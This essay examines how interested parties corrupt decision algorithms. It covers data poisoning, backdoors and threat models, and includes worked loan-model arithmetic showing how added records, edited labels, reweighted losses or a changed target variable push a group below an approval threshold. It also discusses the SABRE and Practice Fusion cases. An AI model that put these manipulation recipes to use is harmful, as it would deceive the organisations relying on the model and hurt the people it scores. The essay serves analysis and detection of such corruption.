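# Data Poisoning and Tampering with Decision Algorithms by Interested Parties

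## How a decision algorithm is built, and what it means to corrupt it

A decision algorithm is a computer system whose score, ranking or recommendation decides, or helps to decide, what happens to a person or an organisation. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and employers to sort job applications. Some apply rules that officials wrote by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a training program finds which features went with which outcomes in records of past cases and produces a model, a formula for scoring new cases. People use the word "algorithm" for the training program, the finished model, or both (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, 2021), and someone who wants different decisions can tamper with either.

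An interested party is anyone who gains or loses by an algorithm's decisions, whether outside the organisation that runs the system (an applicant, a supplier) or inside it (a manager whose bonus depends on the volume of lending). Such a party may use data poisoning, which means deliberately inserting, changing or removing the records from which a model learns. It may also tamper with the software, the settings, or the choice of what to predict.

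### One loan model from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants a program to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. The steps that turn this goal into a working system, and later update it, are called the pipeline. Levy and colleagues warn that these steps overlap and repeat in practice, so presenting them in order is a simplification.

The lender first has to choose an outcome to predict, and it must be one it can look up in its own files, such as whether the borrower defaulted within 24 months. This outcome is the target variable. Senior credit managers normally choose it, although they may leave the choice to whoever builds the model. The choice is often a policy decision, even though it looks like a technical detail. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, a program from Santa Clara County, California, for deciding which homeless people should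 get permanent housing first. Its target variable is whether a person will become a high-cost user of public services in the next year. High cost may well go with high need, but the tool could rank young people too low, since they cost less now and may suffer more over the long run. If nobody has settled such questions beforehand, the model's creators settle them when they choose the target.

The next component is the lender's archive of 10,000 past loans, which records what the lender knew about each borrower on the day of the application. Its data staff control the archive, but applicants filled in the forms, brokers passed them on, and credit bureaus supplied the histories. Each record also needs a label, which is the value of the target variable for that loan. Here, 800 loans are labelled "default". The collections department supplies the labels, and its staff have some say over when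 a late loan counts as a default. In other fields, paid raters or the users of a service do the labelling.

Data scientists at the lender or a vendor then train the model by running a program that adjusts it until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. A real credit model weighs many features at once, but this example uses the simplest kind, which looks up how often similar borrowers defaulted in the past. One small group of borrowers took out 50 of the loans and defaulted on 10, so the model estimates a 20% chance of default for every new applicant from that group.

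The data scientists then test the model on a part of the archive they held back from training, comparing its scores with the known labels. A separate validation team may repeat the test. This catches a model that fits its training records but fails on others. It is much less effective at detecting false records, because the held-back part comes from the same archive and may contain the same falsehoods.

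Somebody, usually the managers who answer for the lender's losses, has to set a threshold that turns the score into a decision. This lender refuses any loan with a score of 12% or more, which excludes the whole small group. A broker who earns commission on that group's loans wants the score to be lower.

After that, engineers deploy the model by connecting it to the system that takes in applications. Applicants and brokers then supply its inputs, administrators manage its settings, and loan officers may be allowed to overrule it. The lender periodically retrains the model by adding recent loans to the archive and running the training program again. Engineers normally oversee this step, and much of it may run automatically. Only loans that the lender granted can produce new labels, so a group that the model shuts out adds no new evidence in its own favour, and its score is still based on the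 same 50 old loans.

When a public agency buys its system from a commercial vendor, as agencies often do, it may control little beyond the threshold and the daily use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper on AI in government agencies, uses the term "infrastructural capture risk" for the danger of depending on whoever builds and maintains these systems.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

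*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a model's life into a training stage, in which it learns, and a deployment stage, in which it scores new cases. Poisoning happens in the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training records, as the broker would by slipping invented, fully repaid loans into the lender's archive. In model poisoning, the attacker directly alters the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, or the updates that form them.

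In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model, say by overstating an applicant's income, but leaves the model unchanged. Each false application yields only one wrong decision, whereas a poisoned model keeps producing them until someone retrains it on clean records.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A loan model with a backdoor could score every ordinary application correctly and still approve any that contained a specific, unusual combination of entries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at decision time, though an attacker with access to the source code can also plant a backdoor through the code.

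This vocabulary has some gaps. A manager who picks a target variable or moves the threshold to favour a friend's business has not falsified any records or broken into any system. Vassilev and colleagues list the training data, labels, parameters and code as what an attacker might control during training. They do not list the choice of what to predict, which an interested party would probably also try to influence.

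### Corruption, error and bias

A misleading score can have an innocent origin. A clerk may have mixed up account numbers when the lender moved its archive and recorded several of the 10 defaults against the wrong borrowers. Or the lender may have once charged this group higher interest, so that its members defaulted more often than they would have on ordinary terms. In that case, the records are accurate, but the score is still unfair to the next applicant. It is also possible that a rival of the broker planted the defaults. The model returns 20% in all of these cases, so the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

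Corruption differs from the other two in being intentional and serving a private interest. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions an attacker wants. Their taxonomy excludes design and implementation flaws, such as plain inaccuracy. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction for government, separating its subject, "the intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of entrusted powerholders", from unintended consequences.

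On this view, the same formula can be honest or corrupt. Ranking homeless people by expected cost is defensible if officials chose it to free money for more housing, but corrupt if a contractor who profits from housing high-cost clients paid for the choice. The same test applies to the broker. Fifty loans are a small sample, and the broker may sincerely think that 20% overstates the risk. It is legitimate for the broker to argue this with the lender, but altering the archive is corrupt even if the broker is right about the borrowers.

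Intention is hard to prove, however, and the public is used to blaming the machine. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues reply that the system had applied the rules that decision-makers gave it. They do not allege corruption, but a corrupt insider could use the same excuse. *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, warns that an attacker could train a system on data already known to be biased and later plead ignorance. It names nobody who has done this, but such a case would be hard to prove because the evidence would look exactly like carelessness.

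### Bribing an official and corrupting an algorithm

Nichols (2019), in *Bribing the Machine*, gave the threat its name in law. He describes it as the intentional distortion of algorithms so that machines decide for the benefit of self-interested third parties instead of the public. His claim that neither legal thinkers nor policy makers had recognised the threat holds only for this particular form of it. Legal scholars had already written about people who game algorithms, and a survey by the law professor Jane Bambauer mentions work on the sabotage of assessment systems as well as computer scientists' research on adversaries. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks, on programs that generate signatures for computer worms and on spam filters, to 2006 and 2008. Nichols added the comparison with bribery, in which an outsider corrupts the making of the algorithm much as a supplier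 pays a kickback to a purchasing officer.

He describes the life cycle of an algorithm, argues that third parties will probably try to corrupt it, and finds that existing legal mechanisms cannot protect it. He proposes transparency about how algorithms are made and what they contain, and accountability for those who corrupt them. A year later, in *Preventing the Corruption of Healthcare Algorithms* (2020), he applied the argument to drug and device makers and called corruption of medical algorithms a likelihood "verging on certainty". He bases these forecasts on what people with a motive and an opportunity tend to do.

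*The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022), the first working paper on the subject from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, defines "corrupt AI" as public power holders' abuse of AI systems for private gain, through designing, manipulating or applying them. This definition starts from the office-holder who abuses a position, whereas Nichols starts from the outsider who pays. The broker fits only Nichols's description, and many schemes would presumably need both an outsider and an office-holder.

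Human officials, the alternative to algorithms, also take bribes. *Tackling Corruption With Agents & ICT* (2017) cites a popular formula that equates corruption with monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An official can most easily be corrupt when nobody else can issue the permit, when the decision is a matter of personal judgment, and when no one checks it. Köbis (2023), in *Bribes for bias*, acknowledges that digital services have long reduced officials' discretion and thus the opportunities for corruption. But much of that discretion moves to the people who choose the target variable, write the code and set the threshold. If one model replaces many officials, the monopoly also grows.

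To get loans through by bribery, the broker has to pay a loan officer for each application or batch of applications, and whoever handles each file could later talk. Other officers still refuse similar applicants, so a colleague who compares files may wonder why. If the broker instead gets the model to score the group below the threshold, every applicant in the group passes at every branch, with no further payments. The approvals are consistent with one another and look like policy. Köbis writes that bribing an individual usually breaks the rules of the game, while corrupting an algorithm changes them. He also says that a bribe might influence 100 people and a corrupted algorithm millions, though these figures are illustrative, not measured.

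Fewer people are also in a position to notice tampering. Köbis argues that shifting decisions to a machine leaves fewer employees who could report wrongdoing, and that those who remain may get less training and lose the skill to spot it. Vendors keep code and training data confidential. The person who tampers never has to face the applicants who lose out and, if questioned, can say that the system is complicated.

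Corruption of a lending model can sometimes be detected. An auditor with a copy of the model can run the same application twice, changing one entry, and compare the scores, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Bad loans also eventually show up as losses, although with a 24-month target variable that may take two years. Both safeguards depend on someone keeping the old versions of the model and having permission to inspect them. Köbis argues from how such systems work and does not compare corruption before and after automation, so it remains open whether automation makes corruption worse overall.

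In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot from the state's information agency AKSHI, would become a minister and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption" (Akin Gump, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, 2025). The online service where Diella helps citizens ended an old system of bribing officials for quick documents, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*. However, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that a King's College London specialist asked whether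 the builders could have set the algorithms to let dubious contracts through.

El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report on the same investigation, found no indication that anyone had used Diella's platform for irregularities. The head of the procurement agency said that those responsible had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, so there was hardly a system to corrupt. The allegations concern tenders run by people at the agency in charge of building the automated version.

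## Who has a stake in the outcome, and what access they have

Security engineers plan a defence around a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants and can do. For a decision algorithm, the threat model needs to cover the attacker's goal, access to the system, knowledge of how it works, and poisoning budget, meaning the number or share of training records the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by goal, access and knowledge, and mention budget when they describe particular attacks.

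Their scheme grew out of *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), in which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks by whether they alter the training or only probe the finished model, whether they target particular cases or any case, and whether they get bad cases through or make the system useless. The paper's running example is an intrusion detector, a program that watches a computer network for break-ins, and its attacker is a malicious outsider. A lender and its brokers both want loans to go out, so their interests are not plainly opposed like those of a network's owner and an intruder.

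### Goal, access, knowledge and budget

An availability attack makes a system unreliable for other people, while an integrity attack makes it produce the predictions the attacker wants. A competitor who wants a rival lender to stop trusting its own model has an availability goal. The broker from the loan example, who wants one small group of borrowers to pass, has an integrity goal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals availability poisoning because accuracy drops so far. But the broker's group took out only 50 of the 10,000 loans, so scoring them wrongly would barely change average accuracy.

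Some goals are harder to classify. A shopkeeper may want the lender to refuse a rival shop. In Barreno and colleagues' scheme, this is a targeted availability attack, which makes the system unusable for a single person or service. Under the newer definitions it looks more like an integrity violation, because the refusal is the prediction the shopkeeper wants. A monitoring team that expects availability attacks to change the averages would miss it.

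Vassilev and colleagues also list breaching privacy as an attacker's goal, which covers extracting information about the training data or the model. Few interested parties would want this information for its own sake, but a copy of the model helps someone plan a stronger attack.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control training records, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs at decision time. Query access lets the attacker submit cases and see the results. The last item, "label limit", is really a restriction, under which the attacker controls records but not their labels. The broker works under this restriction when passing on application forms, because the collections department decides later which loans count as defaults. A collections clerk who controls the labels but not the forms could work with the broker to tamper with both.

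An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, which is full knowledge of the training data and the model, to black-box, which is little more than normal use reveals, with gray-box in between. Vassilev and colleagues treat white-box knowledge as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. That is reasonable for outsiders, but the data scientist who trained the loan model has white-box knowledge, and a loan officer who knows which entries matter has gray-box knowledge. The broker starts with black-box knowledge but learns from each refusal. Barreno and colleagues warned that an attacker could use feedback such as "Request denied" to map which inputs a system accepts. Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A large brokerage might send that many genuine applications in a year, though it can't vary them as freely as a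 researcher varies test inputs.

How many records an attacker must add or change depends heavily on access. The group's score has to fall from 20% (10 defaults in 50 loans) to below the lender's 12% threshold. If the broker could only add invented, fully repaid loans, it would take 34 to bring the score down to 11.9% (10 defaults in 84 loans). A clerk who could edit labels would have to change only five defaults to repayments to bring it down to 10% (5 defaults in 50 loans). A manager who could raise the threshold above 20% would not need to change any records. The share of poisoned records is therefore a poor measure of what insiders can do.

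### The parties and their openings

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) focuses on who the attackers are, and notes that most research on targeted poisoning looks for the best attack technique. The table below also starts with the people involved. Its entries are inferred from each party's role and do not imply that such parties usually cheat.

| Party | Likely goal | Cheapest access | Means of denying intent |
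|---|---|---|---|
| People being scored | A better decision in their own case | Their own application or claim | "I misread the form" |
| Brokers and other intermediaries | Approval for a whole class of clients | The forms they pass on, some of which become training records | "The client gave me those figures" |
| Competitors | Costly errors by a rival's model, or a worse score for the rival | Ordinary customer accounts, reviews and complaints | Their activity resembles that of real customers |
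| Data suppliers | More sales, or better scores for favoured clients | The files they already deliver | Outdated records or matching errors |
| Annotators (people who assign labels) | Less work per label, or a bribe | The labels they assign | Honest disagreement about a borderline case |
| Vendors | Winning and keeping the contract, or favouring another client | Choice of data, code and default settings | Trade secrecy and technical complexity |
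| Employees | A bonus, a bribe or a favour for a friend | Permissions they already hold over labels, settings and overrides | Professional judgment |
| The organisation that owns the system | Profit, or a policy it would rather not admit to | Everything, including the choice of what to predict | "The algorithm decided" |
| States | Control of opponents, money for supporters, or damage to a foreign system | Their own agencies' systems, or pressure on suppliers | Official secrecy |
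| Protesters | Avoiding identification, or exposing and correcting a harm | Their own faces, devices and accounts | Innocent reasons for the same conduct, though many would rather explain themselves |

Outsiders are weaker than the table may suggest, because they can alter a model's training only if its owner uses their data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that users who try to influence a platform by changing the data they give it often can't control when, or whether, it retrains. An applicant who games the form can influence the decision without waiting for the model to be retrained.

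Anyone who can edit a public source that a decision algorithm draws on has the same kind of access as a company with a contract to supply data. For example, *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) lists players of the game Pokémon Go who edited OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, so that the game would place more resources near them.

The table lists states as both possible attackers and owners. Transparency International gives the example of a system manipulated to direct public funds disproportionately to particular regions or political constituencies. A government that owns such a system could do this without breaking into it. Köbis mentions China's "Zero Trust" project, which cross-referenced 150 databases to look for corruption among more than 60 million officials. He warns that whoever controls such a system could easily use it for private or political ends,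 but he doesn't cite a case in which this happened.

### When the owner is the corrupting party

Suppose the lender sells its loans to investors, and its directors also own a car dealership. They tell the investors that the model screens for risk, but privately order the data scientists to tune it so that the dealership's customers pass. Vassilev and colleagues judge integrity against a system's "intended objectives", and by that standard nobody has attacked the system, because the model does what its owners intend. The scheme harms the investors, who had no access to the model.

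Security taxonomies include dishonest suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues discuss suppliers who put malicious code into a model, and firms that could plant backdoors when customers outsource training to them. In these cases, the vendor betrays an honest customer. Their taxonomy has no category for the people harmed when the customer is dishonest or colludes with the vendor.

European law also describes cybersecurity attackers as outsiders. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the threats. Recital 76, in the Act's preamble, refers to "malicious third parties". The directors who own dealerships are not third parties, and they are authorised.

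Kulynych and colleagues had criticised the same assumption in research on algorithmic fairness, most of which relies on a system's provider to repair the harm the system does. In their model, a system with settings θ brings its provider a gain U(θ) and society a real benefit B(θ). A well-meaning provider chooses settings θ* that do well on both U and its own estimate of B. With perfect knowledge of B, it would have chosen θ°. The difference, ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°), is negative when θ* leaves people worse off than θ° would.

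Even an honest provider can cause a shortfall by misjudging what people need. Kulynych and colleagues expect a larger shortfall when the provider has no incentive to care about B or profits by pushing costs onto others. An outsider who managed to measure the shortfall would learn only its size, so a large one is a good reason to investigate the provider but poor evidence of what the provider intended.

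The companion paper *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) cites reports of neglect, unresponsiveness and malevolence among providers, and questions whether they have the incentive or the means to fix problems. Neglect is presumably more common than malevolence, but a regulator cannot rely on the provider to report its own faults in either case.

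Some security measures also help a dishonest owner avoid detection. Vassilev and colleagues list limiting the number of queries and detecting suspicious ones among the defences against model copying. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) observe in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that when a lender keeps its model secret, copying it may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. An owner with something to hide could install these defences and truthfully describe them as good security.

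Albert and colleagues begin with a 2019 challenge from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build machine learning that nobody could deceive. They ask "safe from whom?" and note that the people the security field calls attackers may be pro-democracy protesters or academics checking a system's training data. A facial recognition system can't tell whether the person behind a mask is a protester or a bank robber. In their hypothetical example, a state improves its system each time protesters find a new disguise, and finally moves to iris scans or gait recognition, yet in the vocabulary of attack and defence the state is the victim throughout.

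### What ordinary access can do

Much of the technical literature treats an attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker computes the records or input changes that will move the model most. Interested parties can often manage without this. Kulynych and colleagues collected 17 techniques that people could use against systems that affect them. They classified six of the eight already in use as relying on rules of thumb, and only one as relying purely on optimisation. The collection illustrates an argument and is not a representative sample. In one example, Uber drivers switched off their apps together to push up fares. In another, doctors changed the codes on insurance claims to get higher reimbursements. Entering codes is part of a doctor's job, so no security system would register an intrusion.

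Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. A party with legitimate access also has time to work gradually. Barreno and colleagues point out that an adversary has a chance to shape each change in a model that keeps learning from new data, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. A data supplier could carry out such an attack by slightly skewing a few files each month over several years.

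Optimising an attack still matters to outsiders with a small budget, who need each record to have as much effect as possible, but it matters much less to someone who can ask a colleague to change the threshold.

### Hard cases

Acting intentionally and for private gain is not enough to make a case corrupt, since a private lender seeks its own profit with every setting it chooses. The corrupt cases so far also involve a breach of trust. Either someone secretly departs from the purpose the rightful decision-maker chose, or the owner secretly departs from what it has told the people who rely on the system.

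A vendor might train a credit model on loans from years of low unemployment, so that it predicts few defaults and appeals to a lender that wants to grow. Every vendor has to choose some dataset, and this one may sincerely think that recent good years are the best guide to the next few. If the vendor tells the lender where the data came from, the lender can judge for itself, and a bad result is an error. The choice becomes corrupt if the vendor knows that the data will mislead the lender and hides this to win the contract. Checks for false records would find nothing in either case, because every record is true. The datasets that the vendor tried and rejected would be better evidence, if anyone kept them.

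Users who coordinate to supply honest data are harder to judge. Kulynych and colleagues simulated a bank using a public set of 1,000 German loan records, 800 of which trained the model. They wanted to help applicants with little money in their accounts whom the model wrongly refused. Their method retrained the model with each of many possible extra loans to see which would help most, then selected up to ten for volunteers to take out and repay in full. The volunteers had to be people the current model already accepted, because refused applications add no labels. In the simple lookup model of the loan example, these loans could not help the excluded group. But a realistic model shares its parameters among all applicants, so good loans to one sort of borrower can change the score of another.

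Adding ten loans, or 1.25% of the training data, cut the number of wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other people's loans arrived in the meantime. The bank also granted more loans to people who would not repay, and the number of these loans rose sharply with the seventh added loan. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not show that such a campaign would be easy, because it assumed access to the bank's training data and a diverse group of volunteers with money to spare.

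Kulynych and colleagues call this poisoning but say that it is "not adversarial", because it protects people from harm. The bank might disagree, since it bears the losses. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) similarly calls organised user action in general "not inherently adversarial", while *Sync or Sink* (2025) acknowledges possible malicious uses. Good motives are a weak test, because almost anyone can claim them. It seems better to ask what the participants owe the bank and whether they deceive it. Customers may borrow and repay for whatever reason they like, and if they are open about what they are doing, their campaign is closer to a boycott than to a bribe. It would be corrupt, however, for the broker to secretly pay people to borrow and repay so that future clients would pass. Every record would be just as true, but the broker would be deceiving a lender that relies on the broker's applications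 for an honest picture of demand. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that the parties with the most knowledge and resources would probably win a contest of such techniques, and those are seldom the people whom the model wrongly refused.

An owner who openly changes policy is usually the easiest case to judge. If the lender announces that it will now accept scores of up to 25%, the small group passes and the broker profits, but the lender is risking its own money and its investors can object or leave, so the decision may be foolish but not corrupt. If the change was proposed by a manager whose bonus depends on lending volume, the judgment depends on whether the board knew about the bonus when it agreed.

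A lender may openly use its own money to favour a brother, but openness does not excuse a public official, who is spending public money. A minister might publish scoring rules for tenders that only a brother's company could satisfy. Nobody would be deceived, but the rules would still fit Transparency International's definition of corruption, which depends on private benefit and does not mention secrecy.

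## Changing what the algorithm is trained to predict

The broker from the loan example could invent loans or alter labels to lower the small group's score from 20% to below the 12% threshold, but somebody might find the false entries. The broker could avoid that risk by getting the lender to predict a slightly different outcome, which requires no false entries.

Suppose only four of the group's ten defaults came within six months of the loan. If the lender changes the target variable from default within 24 months to default within six months, the training program counts four defaults in 50 loans. The score falls to 8%, and the lender approves every applicant in the group. All the records are true, and the borrowers are still as likely to default within 24 months as they were before.

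Testing would not reveal the problem, because the validation team would compare six-month estimates with six-month labels and find that they agree. The broker can also reasonably argue that six-month labels let the model keep up with a changing market, whereas 24-month labels take two years to arrive, so the model can't learn from recent loans.

The scheme can fail if someone lowers the threshold. Early defaults are rarer than defaults over two years, so scores fall for other groups too. If half of the archive's 800 defaults came within six months, the average score would drop from 8% to 4%. A careful manager would then halve the threshold to 6%, and the group, at 8%, would still fail. The broker therefore needs either the threshold to stay at 12% or a group that defaults unusually late. With only two early defaults, the group would score 4% and pass even the lower threshold.

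### Losses, weights and past cases

The target is one of several choices that affect who gets a loan. A training program also needs a loss function, a formula that sets the penalty for each wrong estimate. The program looks for the model with the smallest total penalty.

A common penalty for each loan is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's estimate of the probability of default, and *y* is 1 if the loan defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid it. For a group with *d* defaults and *r* repaid loans, the total penalty is smallest when *p* = *d*/(*d* + *r*). With 10 defaults and 40 repaid loans, this is 10/50, or 20%.

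The lender may decide that some mistakes matter more than others. If it multiplies the penalties on defaulted loans by a weight *a* and those on repaid loans by a weight *b*, the best estimate becomes

*p* = *ad*/(*ad* + *br*).

Doubling the weight on repaid loans (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) gives 10/(10 + 80), or 11.1%, and the group passes. A manager could defend this weight because refusing a good customer costs a lender money. Doubling the weight across the whole archive lowers other groups' scores too, and a careful manager would again adjust the threshold. But an insider could give the extra weight only to repaid loans below a certain size, which would favour groups that take out small loans and leave other groups' scores unchanged.

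The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose the lender predicts the money it will lose on each loan, and the group's ten defaults cost $5,000 each while the other 40 loans cost nothing. A model trained on squared errors learns the average loss, $1,000. A model trained on absolute errors, the size of each mistake, learns the median loss, zero. Statisticians often prefer absolute errors because a few extreme cases distort the result less, but in this example the extreme cases are the defaults. A programmer could also hide a change to the penalty in the training code, but would not need to if managers had approved it.

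Someone must also choose which past cases to use. If 20 of the group's 50 loans date from a recession year and account for 7 of its 10 defaults, leaving that year out lowers the default rate from 20% to 10% (3 defaults in 30 loans). An honest analyst might leave the year out as exceptional, but one who wants to help the broker can privately try many selections of cases and propose only the one that gives the desired result.

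### How far a change of target can move a group

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of this choice in a commercial US health care program that selects patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for this help, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

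The selection was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, but insurance claims record spending, so the manufacturer trained the program to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. The manufacturer left race out of the inputs.

The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and illnesses. Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. Among those in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, discrimination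 and lower trust in doctors as possible reasons for the lower spending.

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label each one predicted, and tested them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The paper's better-known rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a separate simulation, which replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill.

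Each model did best on the target it was trained to predict, so comparing their accuracy could not show which target was right. The cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of chronic conditions.

Human review made little difference either. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% that random selection within each band of scores would have produced. Doctors were choosing from a list of patients that the cost target had already shaped.

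Obermeyer and colleagues called the manufacturer's choice of label reasonable, since the care programme aims partly to reduce costs and the rest of the industry uses the same one. They did not allege corruption. When they contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced their finding on about 3.7 million patients and began working with them on a remedy. A new label combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%, with the rest of the model's design unchanged.

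The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% comes from one hospital's patients, so it is not a general estimate of what an interested party could achieve. Changing the target helps or hurts a group only if the two outcomes diverge more for that group than for others. Such gaps are probably common. Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024) cite research suggesting that true outcomes differ in non-random ways from the recorded outcomes used as proxies for them in various contexts, including criminal offending. Anyone with access to good data could look for a gap that serves their interests.

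### Flight listings and opioid alerts

Two older systems show what happens when an interested party can set the objective. American Airlines owned SABRE, which travel agents used to find and book flights on American and its competitors. According to *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business-school case study, an airline that owned such a system could list its own flights first, even when a rival offered a lower fare or a more direct route. It could also charge rivals for better placement. Agents booked about 90% of flights from the first screen, according to the encyclopedia entry *Airline Reservations*, so an owner could gain bookings by changing the order of flights, without falsifying any fares or departure times.

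Accusations that these systems favoured their owners surfaced in the early 1980s. A series of cases from 1983 to 1987 challenged the practice, known as display bias, and US regulators introduced rules against it in 1984. Continental Airlines brought an antitrust suit against American and United, and the economic study *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) grew out of work on that case. Northwest Airlines later complained that software American was marketing to travel agents broke the rules by pushing competitors off the screen. American said it was "mystified" by the claim, according to Aviation Week's *American, Northwest Argue Over Sabre Display Bias Charge*.

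The evidence of intent is much stronger in the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free software for patient records. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts into the software. While a doctor had a patient's record open, an alert would suggest a test, an assessment or a treatment plan. According to the criminal charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), an opioid maker paid $959,700 for one of these alerts.

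The two companies had first discussed using the software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. Instead, they developed an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are long-acting and highly addictive. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the drug company would earn 5.8 to 7.8 times what it paid.

Marketing staff with no expertise in prescribing opioids helped define chronic pain, choose the pain questionnaire and decide which treatments to list. The finished alert prompted doctors to record pain scores and, for patients with chronic or repeated pain, to enter a treatment plan. It listed the treatment options alphabetically, giving extended-release opioids the same standing as physical therapy. While the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for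 chronic pain and, if they did start opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left those recommendations out of the alert.

The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Prosecutors attribute tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to it, because doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That difference may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' emails about their intentions.

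Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from the opioid company and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those remain allegations. In its charge against Practice Fusion, the department identifies the opioid company only as "Pharma Co. X". In a separate charge, *United States of America v. Purdue Pharma L.P*, it accuses Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, of paying kickbacks to Practice Fusion.

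### From written rules to learned models

People wrote the rules for SABRE's display order and the pain alert, so neither is an example of a corrupted target variable. An auditor can search the logic of a written rule for the part that favours an airline or a drug, but a learned model may have no such part. The cost-based health program, for example, never used race, yet its choice of target still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

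Even written rules, however, may not reveal the motive behind them. An alphabetical menu of treatments looks harmless, but the emails showed why opioids were on it. Investigators would probably depend even more on such records when examining a learned model.

An interested party could also influence a trained model by defining what counts as success. A Practice Fusion employee noted that the drug company kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the project's main objective. Suppose the companies had trained a model to decide when the alert should appear, and had labelled each past alert a success if the doctor then prescribed an extended-release opioid. The labels would have been accurate, but training would still have picked out the most receptive doctors and patients without anyone writing a rule about them.

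A bias can also pass from a written rule into a learned model. If a reservation company trained a model on past bookings to predict which flight an agent will choose, the labels would reflect which flights had appeared on the first screen. The model could keep favouring the owner's flights after engineers deleted the biased rule.

### Policy or corruption

A defender of the broker could reply that none of this is tampering, because somebody has to choose a target and any choice will help some people more than others. Levy and colleagues contrast the Silicon Valley tool's use of cost with a housing assistance model that predicts whether people will return to the shelter system. Obermeyer and colleagues say that any of their labels could be justified. If a bad result were enough to prove corruption, everyone who lost out could claim there had been corruption.

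Since the result alone does not reveal the motive, the evidence to look for concerns disclosure, authority and private benefit.

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a system what it is meant to achieve and who helped decide this. Practice Fusion's contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the drug company's products. Practice Fusion's staff kept the sales projections out of the written proposal and presented them orally. When a lawyer at the drug company questioned the project, the material Practice Fusion supplied for legal review did not mention the commercial aim. The settlement later required Practice Fusion to publish its records, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) announced a website with more than 400 documents.

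Authority depends on whether the person who made the choice had the right to make it. A data scientist who switches the lender's target to six months without asking the credit managers lacks that right. But authority is a weak test by itself. Practice Fusion would pass it, because the company owned its software and a physician at each company approved the alert.

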